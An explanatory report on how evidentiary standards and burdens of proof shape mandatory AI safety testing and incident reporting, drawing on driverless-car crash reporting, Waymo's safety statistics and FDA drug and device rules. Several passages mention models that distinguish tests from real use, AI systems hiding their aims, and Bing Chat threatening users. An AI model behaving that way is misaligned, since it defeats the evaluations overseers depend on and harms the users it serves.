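# Evidentiary standards that can delay mandatory AI safety testing and incident reporting

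## What an evidentiary standard is and where it enters a safety law

An evidentiary standard is the amount and kind of evidence that someone must have before making a decision, such as passing a law, ordering a test or blocking a product. Medicines regulators require trial results before a drug goes on sale, and courts require proof of fault before they award damages. In the 2020s legislators began writing comparable rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These rules differ considerably in how much evidence of danger someone must produce before a developer has any duties. A high standard delays or narrows those duties when evidence comes slowly, while a very low one leads developers and regulators to spend money and time on dangers that don't exist.

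### Testing before release, reporting afterwards

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release or use. Testers might ask the model virology questions, have it attack a practice computer network, or pose as malicious users looking for ways around its safeguards (red-teaming). Incident reporting starts later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, defines it as documenting and sharing cases in which developing or using AI has directly or indirectly caused harm. Some schemes also cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

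Testing and incident reporting each make up for weaknesses in the other. Test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. Incident reports can reveal some of what tests miss, but only after the event.

Developers can test their models and report incidents without any law, and most of this activity has been voluntary. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies published or updated risk management plans in 2025. The EU AI Act makes some of this work compulsory. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers of models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them, monitor them and set up incident reporting. The work may be much the same either way, but under a legal duty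 the developer no longer decides alone whether to test, what to test for and who sees the results.

The argument for mandatory testing and reporting rests on companies' incentives. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. The incentive to report incidents is similarly weak. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when Bing Chat, its web-browsing assistant, sometimes threatened users in 2023. But a regulator can verify that a required test took place without learning whether it made anyone safer, a weakness that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* identifies in the EU's approach.

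### Four places where the law can demand evidence

People who call for "more evidence" before regulating AI can mean quite different things, because the demand can enter at four separate points:

- **Passing the law at all.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, after critics had objected that it addressed harms nobody had yet observed.
- **Triggering a duty to test.** A law might require tests of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or only of models that a regulator already has grounds to think dangerous.
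- **Triggering a duty to report.** If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and leaves without damaging anything, a law that counts only deaths and financial losses produces no report.
- **Restricting a product once results are in.** A regulator with worrying test results might have to show that the model would probably cause serious harm before it could block the release.

A strict standard early on makes the later ones harder to meet, because without a law there may be no tests, and without tests a regulator has little evidence to show a court when it wants to stop a release. The condition that brings a duty into force (the trigger) is therefore important. A trigger based on computing power avoids the problem because it requires no evidence of danger, but computing power is a poor proxy for risk. Developers can also now improve a model by using more computation when it answers questions,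 which a threshold on training does not count. Casper and colleagues accept the criticism but think that, for a duty such as registering a model with the government, the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork.

### Who must prove it, and how strongly

The burden of proof determines which side, developer or government, must supply the evidence and loses if it is missing. It matters most when little is known. If tests on a new model are inconclusive, the model goes on sale when the government carries the burden and is held back when the developer does. In 2025 several AI companies acted roughly as though the burden were theirs. They added safeguards to new models because, according to Bengio and colleagues, testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

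The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they know more about their models than any regulator does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind several proposals, including required safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The paper also works out mathematically which rules a regulator could enforce this way. But if the standard is very strict, this burden amounts to a ban. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, so a developer required to prove safety to the level customary in mature safety-critical industries could not release anything.

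How much proof the side with the burden must bring is a separate question. A regulator might worry that a model can help amateurs make a dangerous virus. Reasonable suspicion, the least demanding of the usual standards, requires the regulator to point to specific facts, not just a hunch. One transcript in which the model corrects a laboratory protocol might be enough. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate to support a conclusion, even if another reasonable person would reach the opposite one. American courts often apply this standard when reviewing government agencies' findings. A competent expert evaluation could meet it even if a second evaluation disagreed.

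Preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary standard in civil lawsuits, requires that the claim be more likely true than not. *Epidemiological Evidence and Causation* (1998) puts this at 50.1% of the weight of the evidence. Courts also use stricter standards, up to proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials. Scientific certainty is the strictest standard, though not really a courtroom one. It means waiting until specialists treat the matter as settled, which for the virus example would take several careful experiments with the same result.

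### Why the 95% convention is lopsided

In much of science, a single finding has to pass a test at the 95% confidence level before researchers report an effect. They start by assuming there is no effect, and reject that assumption only if it would produce results at least as striking as theirs less than 5% of the time. This limits false positives, also called Type I errors, which in a safety setting means acting against a danger that is not real. The US Department of Energy's *Type I Error*, which defines the term for chemical detection, gives 0.05 as the usual probability of this error.

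The convention sets no such limit on false negatives, which here means failing to act against a real danger. Their rate depends on the size of the effect and the number of people or events observed. For example, an experiment known as an uplift study might compare 50 amateurs who attempt a laboratory task with an AI model's help to 50 who attempt it without. If the model truly doubles the success rate, from 10% to 20%, a study of this size would still find "no significant effect" about seven times in ten. The false-negative rate is much higher when the harm is rare.

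Readers then tend to find the null result reassuring. Grandjean's *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, describes this misreading in research on toxic chemicals. It also observes that nearly all exposure limits for hazardous substances have fallen over time, as studies found harm at lower doses. That trend is decent evidence that regulators were often too lenient, but weaker evidence of how often early warnings were wrong, since the case studies behind the chapter concern hazards that people recognised too late.

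There are statistical remedies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests in its guidance that analysts decide how large an effect would matter and then test whether the data can exclude an effect of that size, instead of using the standard test of whether there is any effect. Newman, reviewing significance tests in environmental toxicology, recommends setting and justifying the false-positive and false-negative rates in advance.

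Schachtman Law's blog post *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* disputes this line of criticism, arguing that critics confuse statistical significance with the legal burden of proof in order to pass off precautionary judgments as science. The post is right that a result at the 95% level does not mean a 95% probability that the danger is real. But because the 95% level does not measure how probable the danger is, missing it is not a good reason to treat the danger as improbable.

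### When the evidence is enough to act

A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence ought to be. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of acting needlessly and *L* the loss from failing to act. Someone who acts wastes *C* if the danger is not real, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*. Someone who waits loses *L* if the danger is real, so the expected cost of waiting is *pL*. Acting is the better choice when

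*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

This assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, and that *L* already allows for what acting costs when the danger is real.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would cause $1 billion of damage if it were dangerous. Testing it costs $1 million, so the threshold for testing is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Blocking its release costs $500 million in lost revenue and lost benefits to users, so the threshold for blocking is 500/1,500, or about 33%. If the probability of danger, given the available evidence, is 2%, waiting has an expected cost of $20 million. The expected waste is just under $1 million from a needless test and $490 million from a needless block, so a 2% probability easily justifies testing the model but is far too low to justify blocking it. For an incident report that takes $50,000 of staff time and would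 avert a $1 billion loss, the threshold is 0.005%.

Under the formula, requiring a probability above 50% makes sense if the two errors cause equal losses. Requiring 95% makes sense only if acting needlessly causes 19 times the loss of failing to act. In the example, the loss from a needless test is a thousandth of the loss the test guards against, so either standard would be far too strict for a duty to test. The loss from a needless block is half the loss from the disaster, so preponderance is close to the right standard for blocking.

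### What the formula leaves out

A test helps prevent harm only by providing information, and the formula leaves out the value of that information. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, which is too low a probability to justify blocking any one of them, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous and the test flags 180 of them, along with 196 of the 9,800 safe ones. A flagged model is therefore dangerous with probability 180/376, or 48%, which is above the threshold for blocking. For an unflagged model, the probability falls to 0.2%.

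However, if the regulator blocks every flagged model, it also blocks the 196 safe ones, which raises the probability at which testing becomes worthwhile from 0.1% to about 1.2%. A worse test can be useless. If it wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, a flagged model would have only a 16% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator would have no reason to block it on that result alone.

Irreversible harm is also missing. A regulator can lift a block after three months, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters for anyone to download. Where one mistake is permanent and the other is not, there is a case for acting at a lower probability than the formula gives. (Laws can be hard to undo as well, which pulls the other way for anything more permanent than a temporary block.)

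The hardest problem is that nobody may be able to estimate *p*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton whom Casper and colleagues quote, hold that putting a probability on the risk from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate against. If they are right, the formula cannot settle the question, but it can still show how much each side has to claim. In the example, an opponent of testing must be confident that the probability is below roughly 1%, and an advocate of blocking must be confident that it is above a third. Neither needs a precise figure. But this does not help much when the imagined loss is enormous, because the threshold falls towards zero as *L* grows. A frightening enough story would then justify almost any measure, however weak the evidence for the story.

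### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. If policymakers act early, they may get stuck with measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The dilemma arises partly because nobody can reliably predict or explain what a new model will do, and partly because developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Major legislation also typically takes years, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month.

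The emphasis has shifted slightly since the previous year's edition, which said that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary" and that waiting might even make mitigation impossible (quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). The 2026 edition warns that early measures could be harmful and that waiting could leave society "vulnerable".

The danger of waiting for clear evidence depends largely on whether that evidence would arrive before the harm. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that if progress is extremely rapid and systems commonly hide their aims, waiting until the risk of losing control of AI is clear might not leave enough time to prepare. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where harms are severe, but concedes that precautions based on limited evidence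 are more likely to backfire. It still defers addressing some risks until more is known, because it assumes that AI abilities do not usually advance in large sudden jumps. The deferral is harder to justify if that assumption is wrong.

The dilemma is also milder for some duties than for others. Blocking a release on thin evidence may impose a large burden for no benefit. Tests and incident reports are much less burdensome, and they produce some of the missing evidence. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as use it. Casper and colleagues go further, treating ignorance as a reason to regulate how developers work, even where it is a reason to hold off on limiting what they may release. Several jurisdictions have begun to set up testing, disclosure and incident-reporting schemes.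 In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged the new disclosure and reporting rules too recent for anyone to know how useful they would be.

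## Driverless cars: measuring rare deaths and reporting crashes without proof of fault

Showing that a harm is rare takes far more observation than noticing that one is common. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so this was only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company that wants to prove its driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers must first drive them hundreds of millions of miles. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires crash reports without waiting for that proof. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving even if no one has shown that the automation was to blame.

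### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of killing someone in every mile it drives, and it has driven *n* miles without a death. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a record this clean would have only a 5% probability:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

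*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without an event, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the policy institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to cars. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives an *n* of about 275 million miles, all driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

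This test is harsh because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing it by killing nobody over 275 million miles. On average, they would kill about three people over that distance. Cars would need to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers to have an 80% chance of passing.

The test also reverses the usual 95% convention. Kalra and Paddock start by assuming that the cars are at least as deadly as human drivers, rather than that there is no danger, and the data have to overturn that assumption. The 5% limit then applies to wrongly passing a dangerous car, while wrongly holding back a safe one can be far more common. Whoever picks the starting assumption therefore decides who carries the burden of proof. Kalra and Paddock treat holding back a safe car as a serious error too, since delaying a safer technology leaves people exposed to human drivers for longer.

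### Deaths during testing, and proof of an improvement

Any real fleet will eventually have a death. After one death the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3, so the required distance rises quickly. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence for deaths and for reported injuries, which human drivers cause at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles. The figures combine Kalra and Paddock's results with further calculations by the same methods.

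| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The same, with one event | 435 million | 6.2 million |
| The same, with two events | 578 million | 8.2 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |
| A rate 5% below the human one | 215 billion | 3 billion |

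Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes so long because precision depends on the number of deaths observed, and this level requires about 96. Proving an improvement is even harder. The distance required grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so proving a 5% improvement takes nearly twenty times as many miles as proving a 20% one. The last two rows also assume an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With a 50% chance, the 20% case would take 5 billion miles.

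Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations, pilot schemes and regulations designed to be revised regularly as evidence comes in. Part of their argument relied on a fleet size of about 100 cars, which is out of date. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone and drives millions of miles a week. Larger fleets produce evidence sooner, but Waymo drives those miles on public roads after release, mostly as a commercial taxi service, so the public is still exposed before the evidence is available.

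### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three multiplies the probabilities for separate miles, which is valid only if the miles are independent. But cars in one fleet run the same software and can make the same mistake. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into the same closed construction zone. If miles came in blocks of ten that always succeeded or failed together, a million miles would provide only as much information as 100,000 independent miles.

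The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, but companies update their cars' software over the air. Applied strictly, the rule would require restarting the count after every update. Waymo instead pools crashes from all its software releases, because splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable if new releases are usually at least as safe as old ones, but one bad release could go unnoticed in a long pooled record.

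Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Waymo's main cities get very little snow, so its record is a poor guide to winter driving in Minneapolis. Its published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

For AI models that developers update often, independence is the easiest of these assumptions to satisfy in the laboratory, where a tester can draw prompts at random from a large, realistic pool and start a new session for each. Independence fails in actual use, because one person who finds a way around a model's safeguards can share it with thousands of others, and it will usually work on every copy of the model. The assumption that the system doesn't change holds only while the model version, its safeguards and its connected tools stay the same. A developer who updates a model monthly gets at most a month of evidence about each version.

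The match between testing and use is the weakest point. Attackers look for inputs that testers did not try, and Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. If a developer runs 3 million test conversations without a dangerous answer, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in a million, but only for that version and that kind of conversation. How far the result applies to the next version depends on a judgement about how similar the two versions are, which a larger sample doesn't settle.

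### Reporting on an allegation

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the agency served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing services. Existing law let the agency order any person to file reports, so no new statute was needed. The order covers both driverless systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible.

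The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company has five days to report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash had one of these results:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an air bag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing (for driverless systems only).

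Less serious crashes of driverless systems are reported the following month. These are crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage, and those that caused less damage but in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle.

Companies must report a crash once they have "notice" of it, which includes unverified allegations. A newspaper story or a customer's complaint can be enough. Nobody has to find a defect or decide who was at fault, and the order also covers a car that allegedly contributed to a collision between other vehicles without touching them. Companies that fail to report fully and truthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

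NHTSA explained the low standard in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its reply to public comments on the order. It wants reports soon after a crash, while the evidence is fresh, and checking each allegation first would delay them. The agency's older, general early-warning regulations have a stricter trigger for reporting. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), they require a manufacturer to report a death only if a third party has already made a claim or alleged a defect. Those reports arrive quarterly and do not identify vehicles with automated systems. A bereaved family might never suspect the software, and NHTSA would then not learn of the death from these reports.

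The low standard applies only to reporting, while a recall still depends on a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The difference makes sense under the decision rule that weighs the cost of acting against the loss from failing to act, since NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours and about $250 in labour.

### Five years of amendments

Most changes to the order since 2021 have given companies more time to report or reduced what they must report. The original order set a deadline of one day after notice for certain crashes and required an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). An amendment that August made no substantive changes. The second amendment took effect in May 2023. It set a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of when a system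 counts as engaged, according to Walters and Watkins' *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023).

The third amendment, in force since June 2025, abolished the one-day deadline. Companies had complained that the deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, and NHTSA conceded that its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. The amendment also ended monthly reports from companies that had nothing to report. In May 2026 NHTSA left the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation.

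### What the reports are good for

NHTSA uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate and to look for patterns that might indicate a defect. It says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, but it also relies on owners' complaints and news stories, so it is hard to say how many investigations would have happened without the order. In May 2024, the agency began investigating Waymo after a series of 22 reports of possible traffic violations or other unexpected behaviour, including 17 collisions. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that the investigation ended after Waymo updated its software.

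Researchers also use the data to compare automated cars with human drivers. The order suits this purpose badly, mainly because it requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, makes this criticism in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

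Crash counts can be badly misleading if they don't account for miles driven. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

NHTSA replies that the order is an early-warning system that was never meant to produce scorecards, and that it can request mileage when it investigates. This is a fair answer for finding defects, where a single odd crash can be informative, but a less convincing reason not to collect mileage at all. A monthly total from each company operating driverless cars would presumably take little work compared with the crash reports, and without it the public can't tell whether most of these fleets are getting safer.

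IIHS also had to discard hundreds of redundant records from the 2021–2024 data. It then excluded about a quarter of the crashes for reasons such as the automation being off. It judged only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. The rules then in force counted it as a crash when a car scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot. NHTSA accepted that duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion, and since 2025 it has usually required only one report per crash. NHTSA also acknowledges that some companies misclassified driver assistance as driverless technology, or the reverse.

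A low trigger therefore does add noise to the data, but it costs little. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year from roughly 110 companies, taking 19,208 hours (down from 31,319 under the previous version) and about $2.4 million in labour. Some commenters think the agency's estimates are too low, but even a tenfold error would put the total at about $24 million for the whole industry. Researchers can also remove trivial crashes from a database later, but they can't recover crashes that nobody reported.

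NHTSA has been less willing to expand the range of events that must be reported. Commenters in 2026 raised the reporting of near misses, but the agency declined to require it because of the extra burden. As a result, no federal report is required when a driverless car runs a red light and misses a cyclist by a foot. This gap matters more because there are few alternatives to the order. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle agencies, describes the order as the only current mechanism that gives NHTSA timely, mandatory incident data on these systems.

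### Cruise and the missing details

Requiring crash reports without proof of fault ensures that companies file them, but not that the reports are complete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

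California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The dragging was arguably the most important fact for a regulator looking for defects. A human driver had caused the first impact, and even a very good driverless car might not have avoided the second, but Cruise's software then drove the car on with a person underneath. The report NHTSA received described the crash but omitted the dragging, which was the clearest sign of a fault in the system.

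Some commenters have since suggested independent verification of reports. NHTSA declined in 2026, saying that verification would delay information and add to the burden, and that it already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. The objection about delay applies to checks made before a report is submitted, but much less to auditing a sample of reports afterwards. Failure to report is a chronic problem with drug side effects, but it is probably rarer with driverless cars because they record their own crashes in detail.

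### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. The human figure includes an upward adjustment for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which could exaggerate the difference. But Waymo also finds 82% fewer crashes in which an air bag deployed, without any such adjustment. The company did the analysis itself, using public crash reports that others can check. IIHS, working independently with about 50 million driverless miles, found 81% fewer injury crashes.

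There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo gives no separate figure for them because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, or 55 fewer than expected, which implies that it had about three such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. If none of Waymo's crashes was fatal, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles; if all three were, the bound is 2.9. Neither is below the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used as their benchmark. The comparison is rough because their figure is national, counts deaths rather than crashes, and includes freeways.

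The cars probably still cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because they cause far fewer serious injuries and many of the same crashes cause both. Direct proof may also come soon if the improvement is large. If the cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have about an 87% chance of having two deaths or fewer in 578 million miles, which would be enough to beat the national benchmark. But a regulator who insisted on that proof before allowing any driverless service would never get it, because the service has to operate to accumulate those miles.

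### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The construction-zone incident of 5 November had taken place on Route 101 near Burlingame. The day after that incident, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes the DMV's finding that the cars pose "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars continued to operate on city streets.

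The 82% figure is barely relevant to this decision because Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets. The company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Neither side had good statistics on freeway safety, so the outcome depended on which side had to supply them. The DMV put the burden on Waymo, which must show that it has taken effective corrective action before its cars can return.

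The DMV based its case on repeated incidents. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo resumed freeway driving in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions, according to CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A handful of incidents can't establish an injury rate, but it can show that a known fault persisted after an attempted repair, and a car travelling at freeway speed among road workers could easily kill several people.

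The ban could still be a mistake. If Waymo's cars are much safer overall than human drivers on freeways, some passengers who switch to ordinary cars will be worse off. But the ban is temporary and covers only freeways, so a false positive would do fairly little harm.

Under NHTSA's order, by contrast, an incursion without physical contact does not count as a crash, so Waymo would not have had to report one. Federal officials can still learn of such events in other ways. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes NHTSA's July 2026 warning to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. The pattern included cars driving into emergency scenes or blocking ambulances, which can happen without a collision.

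The evidence California wants is also much easier to collect than evidence about deaths. If Waymo's cars passed through 3,000 varied construction zones without an error, using the same software throughout, the rule of three would put their failure rate below one in 1,000. The company says it is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather some of this evidence without exposing road workers to an unsupervised car.

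## Medicines and medical devices: proof before sale and reports on suspicion

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must supply evidence first, whereas in much of the country a company can put driverless cars on the road before anyone has shown that they are as safe as human drivers. Since 1938 the law has required evidence that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 it has also required evidence that the drug works. The standard for reporting possible side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews this evidence, is much lower. During a trial, a company must report an unexpected serious reaction if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. Makers of medical devices must even report some faults that have hurt nobody.

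### Two disasters and the burden of proof

Before 1938 no American law required anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and the liquid killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models that uses the episode as a precedent. FDA historian John Swann says in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that even a basic literature search would have revealed serious problems with the solvent.

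Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act on it within 60 days.

In September 1960 the FDA received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. A German company had introduced the drug in 1956. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, returned the application as incomplete within the 60-day limit. She thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research, and it included no data on long-term toxicity. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug might damage nerves, and she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Doctors in Germany and Australia did not connect thalidomide with severe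 limb defects in babies until late that year. By Swann's count, the drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide.

Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first refused to approve it, and she didn't need any. If the FDA had carried the burden of proof, the drug would probably have gone on sale in the United States about a year before anyone discovered that it caused these defects.

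Thalidomide still reached American patients because the 1938 Act controlled experimental use much less tightly than sales. The company had already given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors as an "investigation", and the doctors passed it on to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. About ten of the 17 or so American babies with thalidomide defects were born to women who received the drug this way.

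### What the 1962 amendments added

The reform that followed had begun as an inquiry into drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings in 1959, and a former drug company executive testified that some products didn't work. Industry and doctors strongly opposed Kefauver's bill until newspapers took up the thalidomide story in July 1962. Both houses of Congress then passed it unanimously.

The Kefauver-Harris amendments require a company to show "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The phrase sets a higher standard in drug law than in courts' review of agencies' findings, because the evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. In practice this came to mean trials that randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, with neither patients nor doctors knowing who received which.

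The amendments also ended the automatic approval of new drugs when FDA did not object. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains that the agency now had 180 days to decide and that no new drug could go on sale without its approval. The agency also had to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone.

Companies must test every new drug before selling it, even if nobody has reported an injury or found a worrying laboratory result. The regulator therefore does not need evidence of danger to require the tests that would reveal it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites an argument by Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

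*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this arrangement approval regulation. It combines compulsory testing with a regulator's power to refuse the product, and each makes the other more effective. The FDA can insist on well-run trials because it can refuse a drug that lacks them, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the FDA's standards are stricter than their own. Companies also want to keep the agency's trust, since much of their future profit depends on drugs it has not yet approved.

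### Much weaker evidence for a report

The required strength of evidence falls sharply once the question is whether to report a problem. The table gives the main federal rules.

| Who reports | What triggers the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Trial doctor, to the company | Any serious adverse event, whether or not the drug seems to be the cause | Immediately |
| Company, to the FDA, for a drug in trials | A serious and unexpected event with a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it | 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening |
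| Company, to the FDA, for a drug on sale | A serious and unexpected event, whether or not the drug seems to be the cause | 15 days |
| Device maker, to the FDA | Information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to do so if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days in some urgent cases |

An adverse event is any medical problem that occurs while someone is using a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. It is "unexpected" if the trial's documents do not already list it at that severity. Federal regulations (eCFR) define "reasonable possibility" as evidence to suggest a causal relationship. This standard requires far less evidence than the controlled trials needed for approval, and probably less than a preponderance of the evidence.

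Companies running trials must also report animal tests that suggest a significant risk to people, according to FDA's *IND Application Reporting*. They must therefore report a finding that a drug causes cancer in rats even if no patient has become ill.

The device rule covers near misses most fully. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, information from any source can trigger a report. Suppose an infusion pump delivers ten times the programmed dose of morphine, but a nurse disconnects it before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer must still report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury. Near misses by driverless cars create no similar federal duty. The device standard requires the manufacturer to judge what would happen if the malfunction recurred, but an engineer who knows why the pump failed can usually do this.

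### The 2010 rule and the audit

A low reporting threshold can also fail. Until 2010 the trial regulation, *IND safety reports*, covered any case with a reasonable possibility that the experience "may have been caused by the drug", but did not define a reasonable possibility. Companies often sent the FDA reports of serious events without enough context to interpret them, according to *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011).

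The FDA published a new rule in September 2010, effective from March 2011. According to CTTI (2021), a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, the FDA told companies not to send urgent reports of individual cases when there was little reason to believe the drug was responsible. For events common among the patients in a trial, companies were to analyse the cases together, comparing how often the events occurred in people who took the drug and in people who did not.

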